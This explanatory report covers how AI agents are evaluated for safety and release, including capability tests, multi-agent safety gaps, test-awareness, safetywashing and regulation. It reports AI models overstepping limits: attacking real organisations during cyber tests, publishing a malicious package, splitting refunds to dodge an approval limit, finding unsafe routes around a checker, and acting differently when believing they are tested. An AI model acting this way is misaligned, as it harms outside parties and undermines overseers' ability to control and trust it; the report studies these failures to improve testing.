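Irregular, a security company, also tested the model on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of "Easy" challenges, 30% of "Medium" ones and 39% of "Hard" ones, but solved none of the "Elite" ones. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14%, 15% and 17% of the "Easy", "Medium" and "Hard" challenges. Both models did better on "Hard" than on "Medium", so the labels are a poor guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model. The unsolved "Elite" challenges are still useful because testers can use them to detect a stronger model. If two models always get into Zero Energy, testers can no longer separate them by success rate, but can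 still compare their time and cost.

Developers use such results to decide which precautions a model needs. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. After preliminary tests, the company said it could not rule out that level for Astra. Zero Energy comes close to this definition, although it is debatable whether an unmonitored network is a hardened target.

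### Conduct during ordinary tasks

An agent that can break into a network won't necessarily do so unasked. In a conduct test, the tester gives an agent a legitimate task and compares the record of its actions with the rules. Rabanser and colleagues measure compliance this way, as the share of tasks in which an agent broke no rule.

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, recommend combining conduct with correctness:

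safe success rate = tasks completed correctly with no rule broken / all tasks

If the refund agent gets 460 of 500 cases right and breaks a rule in 30, for instance by skipping an approval or looking at someone else's order, its safe success rate could be as low as 86%. The rate is that low if all 30 violations were in cases it got right.

Measuring safety and task completion together can expose defences that only seem to work. Dantas and colleagues describe a τ-bench study in which a checker blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. A tester who counted only blocked actions would have judged the checker a success. The finding comes from one study, and the review by Dantas and colleagues gives seven of the field's nine main claims its lowest rating for certainty.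 The review also cites a safety benchmark of 2,000 cases on which none of 16 agents scored above 60%, but its search for studies was in May 2026, so the figure predates GPT-6.

Some conduct tests check for specific actions that have caused trouble before. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test that gave models a cybersecurity exercise as their only task and checked whether they attacked targets outside it. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they install. Other language models simulated the whole environment, so no attack could reach anything real. GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

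The newer model may have a higher rate because it is better at carrying out the attacks, like the more capable models in AgentDojo, rather than because it is more inclined to break rules. A tester can distinguish these explanations by counting attempts as well as completed attacks.

### Groups of agents

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents. Testing each agent alone is a component test, and it can miss problems that appear only when the agents work together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams of copies of the same model.

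In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. The instructions set a safety goal, to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases, and a business goal, to keep the average cost at or below $1,000. The researchers tested each program on 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. If the program treats n of them, the average cost is

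$500 + $35 × n

The safety goal requires treating at least 27 patients, for an average of $1,445. The business goal allows treating only 14, which would miss at least half of the sepsis cases. Since no program can meet both goals, the test measures which one the agents give up.

The single agent wrote the whole program. The team had a manager, who divided the work into eight parts, and eight programmers, who each wrote one part. The researchers did about 30 runs for each combination of model and set-up. The table shows how much lower the team's safety score was than the single agent's. For the sepsis task, the score is the share of cases caught. For the second task, recommending news articles, it is the share of recommendations that were not misinformation.

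| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 points lower | 3 points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 12 to 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 to 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 12 to 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 12 to 17 |

Mythos Preview's 59-point gap amounts to about 16 more missed cases among the 28 patients. The same model had the smallest gap on the news task, so a team's result on one task does not reliably predict its result on another.

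Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap between single agents and teams to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for someone else. Team members were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to fix the problem once they discovered it. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. The difference was 4 points among runs that were alike in testing, discovery and repair.

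Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged from the transcripts whether anyone had tested or fixed the program, but the researchers had told it how each run ended, which weakens this analysis. Although it had to support its judgements with quotations, knowing that a program missed half its patients could still have influenced what it looked for. On the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

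The experiments with different team structures are stronger evidence, because the researchers changed the structure themselves. Neither a group chat nor having agents review each other's work reliably helped, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. In the most reliable remedy, the manager first wrote down the safety requirements, and one agent was in charge of the whole program's safety and could change any part of it. This brought most teams close to the single agent's level on both tasks.

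The study covers only Claude models, and it treats the single agent's choice as the right one. Few people would object to that when the alternative is untreated sepsis, but in other tasks, a team that gives more weight to cost might be doing what its owner wants. If an owner splits the refund agent into three agents, one to read messages, one to check the policy and one to pay, they should test the whole group on cases where every step looks reasonable but the refund is wrong.

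### Hacking tests that reached real systems

Testing for dangerous behaviour can itself cause harm. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during hacking tests. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, and gave a fuller assessment.

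| Model | What happened |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious package in PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used a password or key from one of them to enter a security company's database |
| An internal research model | It broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, it attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target |
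| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |

Each model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. Each was told it had no internet access, but the test environment, built by an outside company, was misconfigured and left the connection open. The models ran without their usual cyber safeguards, as is normal in such tests.

#### The test environments

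The incidents show that a test environment needs to be disconnected from the internet even when the model is told it is offline. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. A tester can check the isolation before each run by trying to reach an outside address from inside the environment, and can stop the run if any traffic leaves it. The instructions were also incomplete because they did not specify which systems the model was allowed to attack.

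The damage can also go unnoticed. Anthropic found the January incident only in August, after its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. A wider search of 481 million transcripts then found no other cases as serious.

AISI had a similar incident for a different reason. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. Hacking tests are less realistic without internet access, because real attackers have it. According to AISI, the exercise covered seven models and 122 runs. In a small number of runs, the agents used the internet to act against real targets.

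AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access, began monitoring runs as they happened and reconsidered the design of its tests. The institute resumed most of the paused tests around the start of October. The router error in Zero Energy had much milder consequences, but it shows that test networks are software too and also need testing.

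#### The models

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures and said that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they thought the targets were simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September. The models had often written that they were in a simulation, but Anthropic concluded that their reasoning was biased towards this view and that they had pursued the task recklessly.

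The best evidence comes from a test in which Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each output the model had received during the incident, one at a time. The copies judged that 79% of these outputs probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about only 1%.

Anthropic also restarted the model from points partway through the transcript and added stronger signs that the internet was real. Just before it committed to publishing the package, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of runs with these signs, compared with about 11% without them, but it went ahead in about 45% of runs either way. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to publish the package instead.

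A reminder to stay within the task's scope stopped the model 90% of the time if it came just before the next action, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. A developer who tests the refund agent's $200 rule in short conversations should therefore also test it in long ones, where the instruction came many turns earlier.

The false statement about internet access excuses some of this behaviour, because a person whose employer said a network was a simulation might also dismiss a few signs to the contrary. It is a poor excuse for Opus 4.7, which identified its target as a real company and assumed without checking that it was allowed to attack it. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to hack anything, and found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

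The company's tests before release had not predicted any of this. They had never included an exercise that showed signs of being both simulated and real and could not be solved within the permitted systems. When Anthropic built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. The three incidents reported in July involved only six runs among the 141,000 transcripts. The behaviour was rare in the records mainly because the situation that triggered it was rare, so a large number of uneventful runs can be falsely reassuring.

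### When a model thinks it is being tested

In Anthropic's replication, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in about 30% of runs, but in every case only after generating text that correctly described the environment as simulated. The result therefore doesn't show what they would do to a real company, and Anthropic is cautious about generalising from it.

A model that treats tests differently from real work can make the results wrong in either direction. It may take more risks because it thinks nobody can get hurt, in which case the test overstates the danger. It may also follow the rules more carefully because it expects someone to grade it. Suppose the refund agent skips an approval in 1% of cases when it takes the situation for a test and in 6% when it doesn't. If it recognises 80% of the test cases as tests, the measured rate will be

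0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 6% = 2%

If it mistakes 5% of real requests for tests, the rate in use will be 5.75%, almost three times as high.

A metamorphic test can measure how signs of a simulation affect an agent's behavior. It changes only those signs, such as obviously invented company names, and compares how often the agent breaks a rule. If the rates differ, the more realistic version is probably the better guide to actual use, though it has to run in an environment that really is sealed off. This approach is more useful than only asking a model whether it thinks it is in a test. When Anthropic altered the evidence about Mythos 5's surroundings, the model's statements about them changed a great deal, but its actions barely changed.

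### Answers to questionnaires

Many safety benchmarks avoid these dangers because the model only has to say what it would do in a described situation. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give an example from the TrustLLM benchmark. The model has to imagine that it is a babysitter and make an easy choice between keeping the child safe and exposing the child to something potentially lethal.

They argue that such a test can measure an agent's safety only if two assumptions hold. The first is that a model's answers about a situation match what it would do when software connects it to tools and lets it act. The second is that its behaviour in some situations carries over to other situations that matter. They focus on the first assumption and give four reasons to doubt it: an agent receives different inputs, has different actions available, interacts with its surroundings over time and processes information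 differently.

Their example shows how the inputs differ. A questionnaire might state that the company will replace the model tomorrow, mention that the model could secretly copy itself, and ask whether it would. A working agent would see chat messages about lunch, a fire safety policy and an email about a software upgrade. It would have to infer without help that the email concerned it and that copying itself was an option.

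The same thing could happen to the refund agent. It would say no if asked whether it would refund $360 without approval. But if a customer returned three lamps at $120 each, the agent might issue three separate refunds without adding them up.

Anthropic's investigation supports the argument, although the company wasn't testing it. Mythos 5 recognised signs of a real system when it saw them one at a time but mostly missed them during a long task. Anthropic also mentions that Claude Fable 5 took part in price-fixing in a simulated business after describing the practice as unethical.

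These are individual cases, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their evidence is preliminary and the question is still open. Questionnaires may predict some kinds of behaviour well. Psychologists check this for people by comparing, for example, answers about extraversion with how sociable the respondents are. AI researchers could do the same by giving many models both a questionnaire and a matching task with real tools. Until then, a good score is evidence only that a model can identify the right behaviour.

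### Safety scores that follow general capability

A safety benchmark may also measure something other than safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether models score well on safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning and put them on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests that best captured the differences between models. This gave each model a single capability score, which accounted for about 71% of the variation in the test results.

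Finally, they calculated how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. In the table, a higher benchmark score always means safer behaviour.

| Benchmark | What it is about | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82% |
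| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people alike in decisions | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful choices in text adventure games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −67% |

The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA correlated with capability at least as strongly as a typical capability test. A company could raise these scores by training a larger model and advertise the increase as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. Sycophancy got worse as models became more capable, so a company could not improve that score just by training a larger model.

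The correlation between a safety benchmark's scores and models' general capability can depend as much on the scoring formula as on the subject tested. Across models, the Brier score, which rewards accuracy as well as calibration, had a correlation of 95.5% with general capability, while a measure of calibration error had a correlation of only 20%.

An improvement can be real even when the correlation is high. A pedestrian detector that misses fewer people is safer even if the only reason is a larger network. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems cause fewer accidents, but they object to counting the gain as the result of safety research. The correlations are also imprecise because the sample has only 26 models. Another benchmark of human preferences had a measured correlation of 62%, which is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 30% to 80%.

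Later results suggest that safety does not always improve with capability. On the sepsis task, the most capable model had the largest gap between team and single agent, and GPT-6 Astra made more unauthorised attacks in AISI's simulations than its predecessors. However, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved better than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's replication. These tests record actions, whereas ETHICS and TruthfulQA mostly test knowledge, which general training improves most reliably.

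Ren and colleagues note that a low correlation with general capability does not guarantee a benchmark's quality either. MACHIAVELLI measures something clearly distinct from general capability, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young class it as a questionnaire because the model picks its actions from a short written list. If a benchmark is meant to track progress in agent safety, its scores should not rise just because models become more capable, and they should predict what agents do with real tools.

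## Turning separate test results into a release decision

By this stage, the refund agent's owner may have a success rate, a P99 latency, an attack success rate and a list of broken rules. To decide whether to release the agent, the owner needs a required result for each test. It is best to set these requirements before running the tests, because an owner who has already seen a score of 91% tends to decide that 91% is good enough.

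### From a system requirement to a model test

The Software Engineering Institute uses a method borrowed from software architecture, which Brower-Sinning, Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *Using Quality Attribute Scenarios for ML Model Test Case Generation*, adapt to learned models. Developers and the system's owner turn each vague requirement into a scenario with six parts. For the refund agent's time limit, the parts might be these:

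| Part | Refund agent |
|---|---|
| Source of the stimulus | Customers |
| Stimulus | A request for a refund |
| Environment | The busiest hour of the week |
| Artifact | The model |
| Response | A decision and a complete reply |
| Response measure | 99% of replies within the limit |

The tester uses the stimulus and its source to decide what data to collect, the environment to decide what conditions to recreate, and the response measure as the condition for passing. If the order database and the payment service never take more than a combined 1.5 seconds, the model can take up to 3.5 seconds of the owner's 5-second limit.

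The paper's example is an app that identifies flowers in a botanical garden. The model has to be at least 90% accurate in every section of the garden. On the cheap devices the garden lends to visitors, it may use at most 30% of the processor and 512 megabytes of memory. The model should also recognise blurred pictures as often as sharp ones, which the tester checks with a significance test. This condition is less convincing, because if the model passes whenever the difference is not significant, a tester can make passing easier by using fewer pictures. It would be safer to set the largest acceptable drop, say 2 percentage points, and use enough pictures to rule out a bigger one.

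The institute built the method into MLTE (Machine Learning Test and Evaluation), an open-source tool and a process for using it. Model developers and the system's owner first agree on goals, measures and baselines, and record them on a "negotiation card". One example on the card is accuracy above 90% at identifying voices. The developers work on the model until it beats the baseline. The two sides then negotiate again, this time over requirements beyond accuracy, such as robustness, fairness and running costs (Maffey, Dotterrer and colleagues, 2023, *MLTEing Models*). The developers write a test for each requirement, and the tool puts the results in a report.

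If the owner is unhappy with the results, the two sides negotiate again. This makes sense when a requirement was unrealistic, but it also lets a team weaken a requirement after a bad result. Brower-Sinning and colleagues report that MLTE helped several teams in one organisation catch failures before production. The evidence is user feedback reported by people who work on the tool, and there was no comparison group.

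### Limits that come from the rest of the system

MLTE organises its example tests by the quality model that Lewis and colleagues published in 2026. They started with 163 attributes from three ISO standards and two earlier papers, merged the duplicates, and kept those that a developer can test on the learned component alone. This left 30 attributes in seven categories.

| Category | Attributes | Examples |
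|---|---|---|
| Behaviour analysis | 4 | Testability, monitorability |
| Confidence | 3 | Functional correctness, explainability |
| Consistency | 2 | Repeatability, reproducibility |
| Continued operation | 6 | Time behaviour, resource utilisation, robustness |
| Maintenance and evolution | 7 | Retrainability, portability |
| Responsible AI | 6 | Fairness, health and safety risk |
| Security and privacy | 2 | Resistance, privacy |

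Only one of the 30 attributes, functional correctness, covers accuracy. Seven concern maintenance, while a single attribute, "resistance", covers every attack from doctored photos to hidden instructions. A developer who wrote one test per attribute would therefore barely test security.

Some properties can only be tested on a whole system. One is co-existence, a term from ISO/IEC 25010 for sharing an environment with other products without harming them. It still sets limits for the model. If the refund agent shares a 24-gigabyte graphics card with the shop's product search, and the search needs 14 gigabytes, the refund model has to fit into the remaining 10. An uncompressed model of 16 gigabytes would not fit, so the developer would have to use a 4-bit copy, which takes about 4.5.

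The developer can check the memory limit on its own. But compression can change which requests a model refuses, so the developer also has to repeat the accuracy and safety tests on the compressed copy. Then someone has to run the agent and the search together at the busiest hour to see whether they slow each other down.

Lewis and colleagues left out scalability for a similar reason, even though it was among the ten properties practitioners mentioned most. A scalability test mostly tests the servers, and the model affects the result through its speed and how easily a company can run more copies of it.

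Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues (2023), in *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, divide testing into three stages: the component, integration and deployment, and use after release. They found a lot of research on testing components but little on testing whole systems in the two later stages. The US Department of Defense's *T&E of AIES Guidebook* (2025) says that AI systems often change too quickly for testers to generalise from particular results to a decision to buy. It recommends involving testers early in development.

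### The ML Test Score

An early checklist for release came from Google in 2017, when Breck, Cai and colleagues, in *The ML Test Score*, described 28 tests in four sections of seven: data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A team earns half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the result, or a full point for running it automatically and repeatedly. It adds up the points in each section, and the lowest total is the final score:

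score = min( data, model, infrastructure, monitoring )

A score of zero means the system is more of a research project than a product. A score above 3 is appropriate for a mission-critical system, and one above 5 is exceptional. If the refund agent's developer had 6, 5, 4 and 0.5 points, the last for monitoring, the average would be 3.9, but the score would be the lowest of the four, 0.5, and only better monitoring would raise it. Breck and colleagues warn that a system at this level may have serious holes in its reliability.

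No single test was used by more than 80% of the Google teams surveyed. During interviews with 36 teams, one team discovered that a thousand lines of code preparing its model's inputs were untested. Another realised that it had no way to detect poor predictions confined to a single country.

The score measures how much a team tests, so a team can earn a full point for a test on which its model does badly. None of the 28 tests involves an attacker. The score is more useful as a reminder of what to test than as the basis for a release decision. *Technology Readiness Levels for AI & ML* (2020) treats it in roughly this way, recommending a scorecard of this kind when engineers integrate a model into a product, alongside tests of critical scenarios for the product's particular use.

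Breck and colleagues also suggest setting two limits on the error rate for each important group of cases. An absolute limit might require fewer than 5% errors, and a relative limit might allow a rise of less than 1 percentage point since the last release. If errors start at 2% and every release adds 0.9 points, every release passes the relative limit, but the fourth breaks the absolute limit. The relative limit catches a sudden jump from 2% to 4%, which the absolute limit would allow.

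### Averages, thresholds and safety cases

A weighted average multiplies each result by its importance and adds them up, so a strength in one property can make up for a weakness in another. That suits properties the owner would trade against each other, such as cost and speed, but not requirements the system must meet.

Minimum thresholds prevent this kind of compensation because the system has to pass every one. *Maturity Framework for Enhancing Machine Learning Quality* (2025) includes an example report on a system that had a quality score of 84 out of 100 but a maturity level of only 1 out of 5, because its code had no unit tests. The report rated it insufficient because such an important system required level 5.

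Requiring a system to meet a threshold on every test can also lead its owner to reject a good system. If a satisfactory system has a 5% chance of failing each of ten independent tests through bad luck, it has about a 40% chance of failing at least one. An owner who adds tests without making each more precise will reject more good systems.

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, with evidence for each step. Zhou describes AMLAS, a framework for building one for a learned component from a hazard analysis, plans for managing the data, and evidence of robustness in the conditions of use. Part of a safety case for the refund agent might look like this:

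| Claim | Evidence | What could make the claim false |
|---|---|---|
| No order gets more than $200 without approval | Exact tests of the code that enforces the limit | The agent can reach the payment service another way |
| Staff reject wrongful requests for approval | A trial with fake requests mixed into the queue | Staff stop reading carefully when they are busy |
| The owner notices a new fraud within a day | A drill with simulated fraud | The fraud consists of many small refunds |

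The right-hand column is the most useful because it shows the tester where to look next. But the people who write a safety case usually want the system released, and may leave out doubts that an outsider would raise.

### Choosing between two versions of the refund agent

The owner has two new versions to choose from. On the same 500 cases, version A succeeded in 470 but made two unauthorised refunds, both times by splitting a large refund into several payments below $200. Version B succeeded in 455 and made no unauthorised refunds.

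| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 94% | 91% |
| Cases without an unauthorised refund | 99.6% | 100% |
| Average with equal weights | 96.8% | 95.5% |
| Zero tolerance for unauthorised refunds | Fails | Passes |

The average favours A, and would do so unless unauthorised refunds counted for more than 88% of the score, because the two versions differ by 3 points in success but only 0.4 points in unauthorised refunds. The zero-tolerance threshold favours B.

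Neither difference is statistically conclusive. If A alone succeeded on 40 of the cases and B alone on 25, A's 3-point lead would have a margin of error of about 3.1 points. If both versions were equally likely to make unauthorised refunds and made two between them, A would have made both about a quarter of the time.

A has already broken the rule, which is enough to justify rejecting it under a zero-tolerance rule. B's clean record doesn't establish that it follows the rule, because by the rule of three B could still make up to 600 unauthorised refunds a month.

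Putting a dollar cost on the mistakes would make the average more meaningful. If each failure takes $4 of staff time, A's higher success rate saves $12,000 a month. At the measured rate, A would also make 400 unauthorised refunds a month. If B makes none, A's saving would disappear if those refunds cost an average of $30 each. But the measured rate is based on only two events, so the true number could be anywhere from about 50 to 1,400 a month, which puts the break-even cost between about $9 and $240 per refund.

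The most informative further test would use returns of several items worth more than $200 in total. If 50 of the 500 cases were like this, A split the refund in 4% of them. To rule out the same rate for B with 95% confidence, testers would need 74 such cases without a split. To rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence, they would need about 3,000.

A cheaper fix would be to have the harness add up all the refunds on an order and ask for approval when the total passes $200. This would work whichever model the owner picks. The owner could then run both versions on 2,000 ordinary cases. This would cut the margin of error to about 1.6 points and probably settle whether A is more accurate.

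### Trade-offs between properties

Sometimes no version is best on every measure because the properties conflict. The best-known case is the conflict between accuracy and adversarial robustness. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018), Aleksander Madry and colleagues trained image classifiers on pictures that an attack program had altered. Compared with ordinary training, this lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 95.2% to 87.3% but raised accuracy under attack from 3.5% to 45.8%.

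More data can ease this conflict. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Yair Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled pictures to the training data. Their network reached 89.7% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 62.5% under attack, compared with 84.9% and 55.4% for a strong method without the extra pictures. Both figures rose, so part of the apparent trade-off came from a shortage of data. Accuracy on unaltered pictures was still more than 5 points below that of a network with no protection.

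Similarly, only some defences against prompt injection make an agent less useful. An owner should therefore measure a trade-off before accepting it. If the measurements confirm it, Brower-Sinning and colleagues recommend asking the people who will use the system to rank the properties early. In their garden example, users might decide that running on a cheap device matters more than being accurate in every condition.

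### What rules and standards ask for

TS 42119-2, a technical specification published in November 2025 (ISO, 2025), applies an existing series of software testing standards to AI (ISO/IEC, 2025). Testers identify a system's risks and use them to choose test practices, including specialised tests of the data and the model. Companion documents cover red teaming and language models that respond to prompts. The specification's stated scope is choosing suitable tests and does not include pass marks for particular products.

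#### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, and Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use and protect it against faults, poisoned data and altered inputs. Article 9 requires them to test the system against measures and thresholds defined beforehand to suit its purpose. High-risk uses include sorting job applications and assessing people's credit, but a refund agent would probably not count.

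The rules for such uses apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. Lawmakers postponed both dates in July 2026 through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the Commission had wanted to link them to readiness, but the final law set fixed dates. The rules could therefore take effect before the supporting standards are finished.

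A system that conforms to those standards is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the law. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management for organisations that provide AI. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists drafts on risk management, human oversight, cybersecurity and accuracy in computer vision.

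CEN and CENELEC's draft cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282* (2026), went out for comment in May. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* summary, the standard will provide "objective criteria" for judging technical solutions, though these criteria need not be numerical.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the final vote on a standard if the earlier consultation goes well, and to address comments from that consultation in the next version. A company could therefore comply with a standard that has known faults. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) calls on the Commission to make the process more open.

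#### The US commitments

The American approach is voluntary so far. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

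#### Who sets the numbers

| Document | Numeric threshold | Who chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| MLPerf Inference | Yes, for accuracy and latency on each task | The benchmark's organiser |
| IEC 61508 | Yes, for dangerous failures per hour | The standard |
| ML Test Score | Only for the amount of testing | Google's engineers |
| TS 42119-2 | None in its stated scope | The developer, based on risk |
| AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | None | The provider, before testing |
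| US commitments | None announced | Not yet settled |

Fixed thresholds work for a narrow task, but a law that covers both job applications and medical devices can't sensibly require 95% accuracy from each. If developers set their own thresholds instead, they can choose easy ones. The AI Act's duty to declare accuracy helps a little, because buyers can compare systems if the developers used similar test data.

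### Who does the testing

Someone who has promised customers a launch date is a poor sole judge of whether the tests went well. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models deals with this by separating four jobs. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes them as overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The refund agent's owner could do something similar on a small scale by letting the finance department, which bears the losses, decide whether the agent has passed.

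Two AI companies have gone further and given outsiders internal access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR and three other organisations.

| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
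|---|---|---|
| Who | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within an agreed scope |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto reports | Assessors publish independently |
| Company's powers | Can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. Delaying a warning can matter as much as redacting it, because a warning published after release comes too late for the first customers. Both companies also choose their evaluators, so one who is too critical might not be invited back. These arrangements are still much better than relying on the developer's own figures. Epic's sepsis model, for example, did much worse in outside researchers' tests than in the company's.

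### The case against more required tests

The cost of required tests is hardest on small companies. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, cites a Commission estimate that complying with the rules on certain high-risk systems costs €23,850 to €40,400 per system. A start-up with three such systems would pay up to €121,200. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the July changes were mostly cosmetic and only provided more time.

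The lawmakers say the burden was heavier than expected because the standards and the national authorities were late. They have an interest in blaming the timetable instead of the requirements, but their explanation is plausible, because a company that doesn't know which tests will count may pay for the wrong ones. Finishing the standards would help with that, but it wouldn't address Raposo's complaint that the requirements themselves are excessive. Scaling the tests to the possible harm would partly address it, since a system that can only lose $200 at a time doesn't need the same evidence as one that screens patients.

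Delay can also do harm, as Waymo argues in defence of releasing driverless cars early, but this argument only works for a system already safer than what it replaces. A staged release is a reasonable compromise when failures are minor and reversible, such as a wrongful $40 refund, but much less so when the first failure could kill someone.

The most serious objection is box-ticking, because a useless test is worse than none if people trust it. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the dangers that caused the fire, largely because the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work as paperwork.

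At Google, by contrast, experienced teams found real gaps just by answering the ML Test Score's questions. The Google interviewers were looking for problems, whereas the Nimrod team was documenting a conclusion it already believed. A law that requires testing can't create that attitude, but it can require someone with no stake in the release to try to disprove the claim.

Another weakness of rules that name a particular test is that developers can tune their systems to it, and its questions or attacks become outdated. Requiring developers to publish a claim, a threshold and their evidence would allow better tests to be used. This requirement would be harder to enforce, because the regulator would need staff who can judge developers' arguments.
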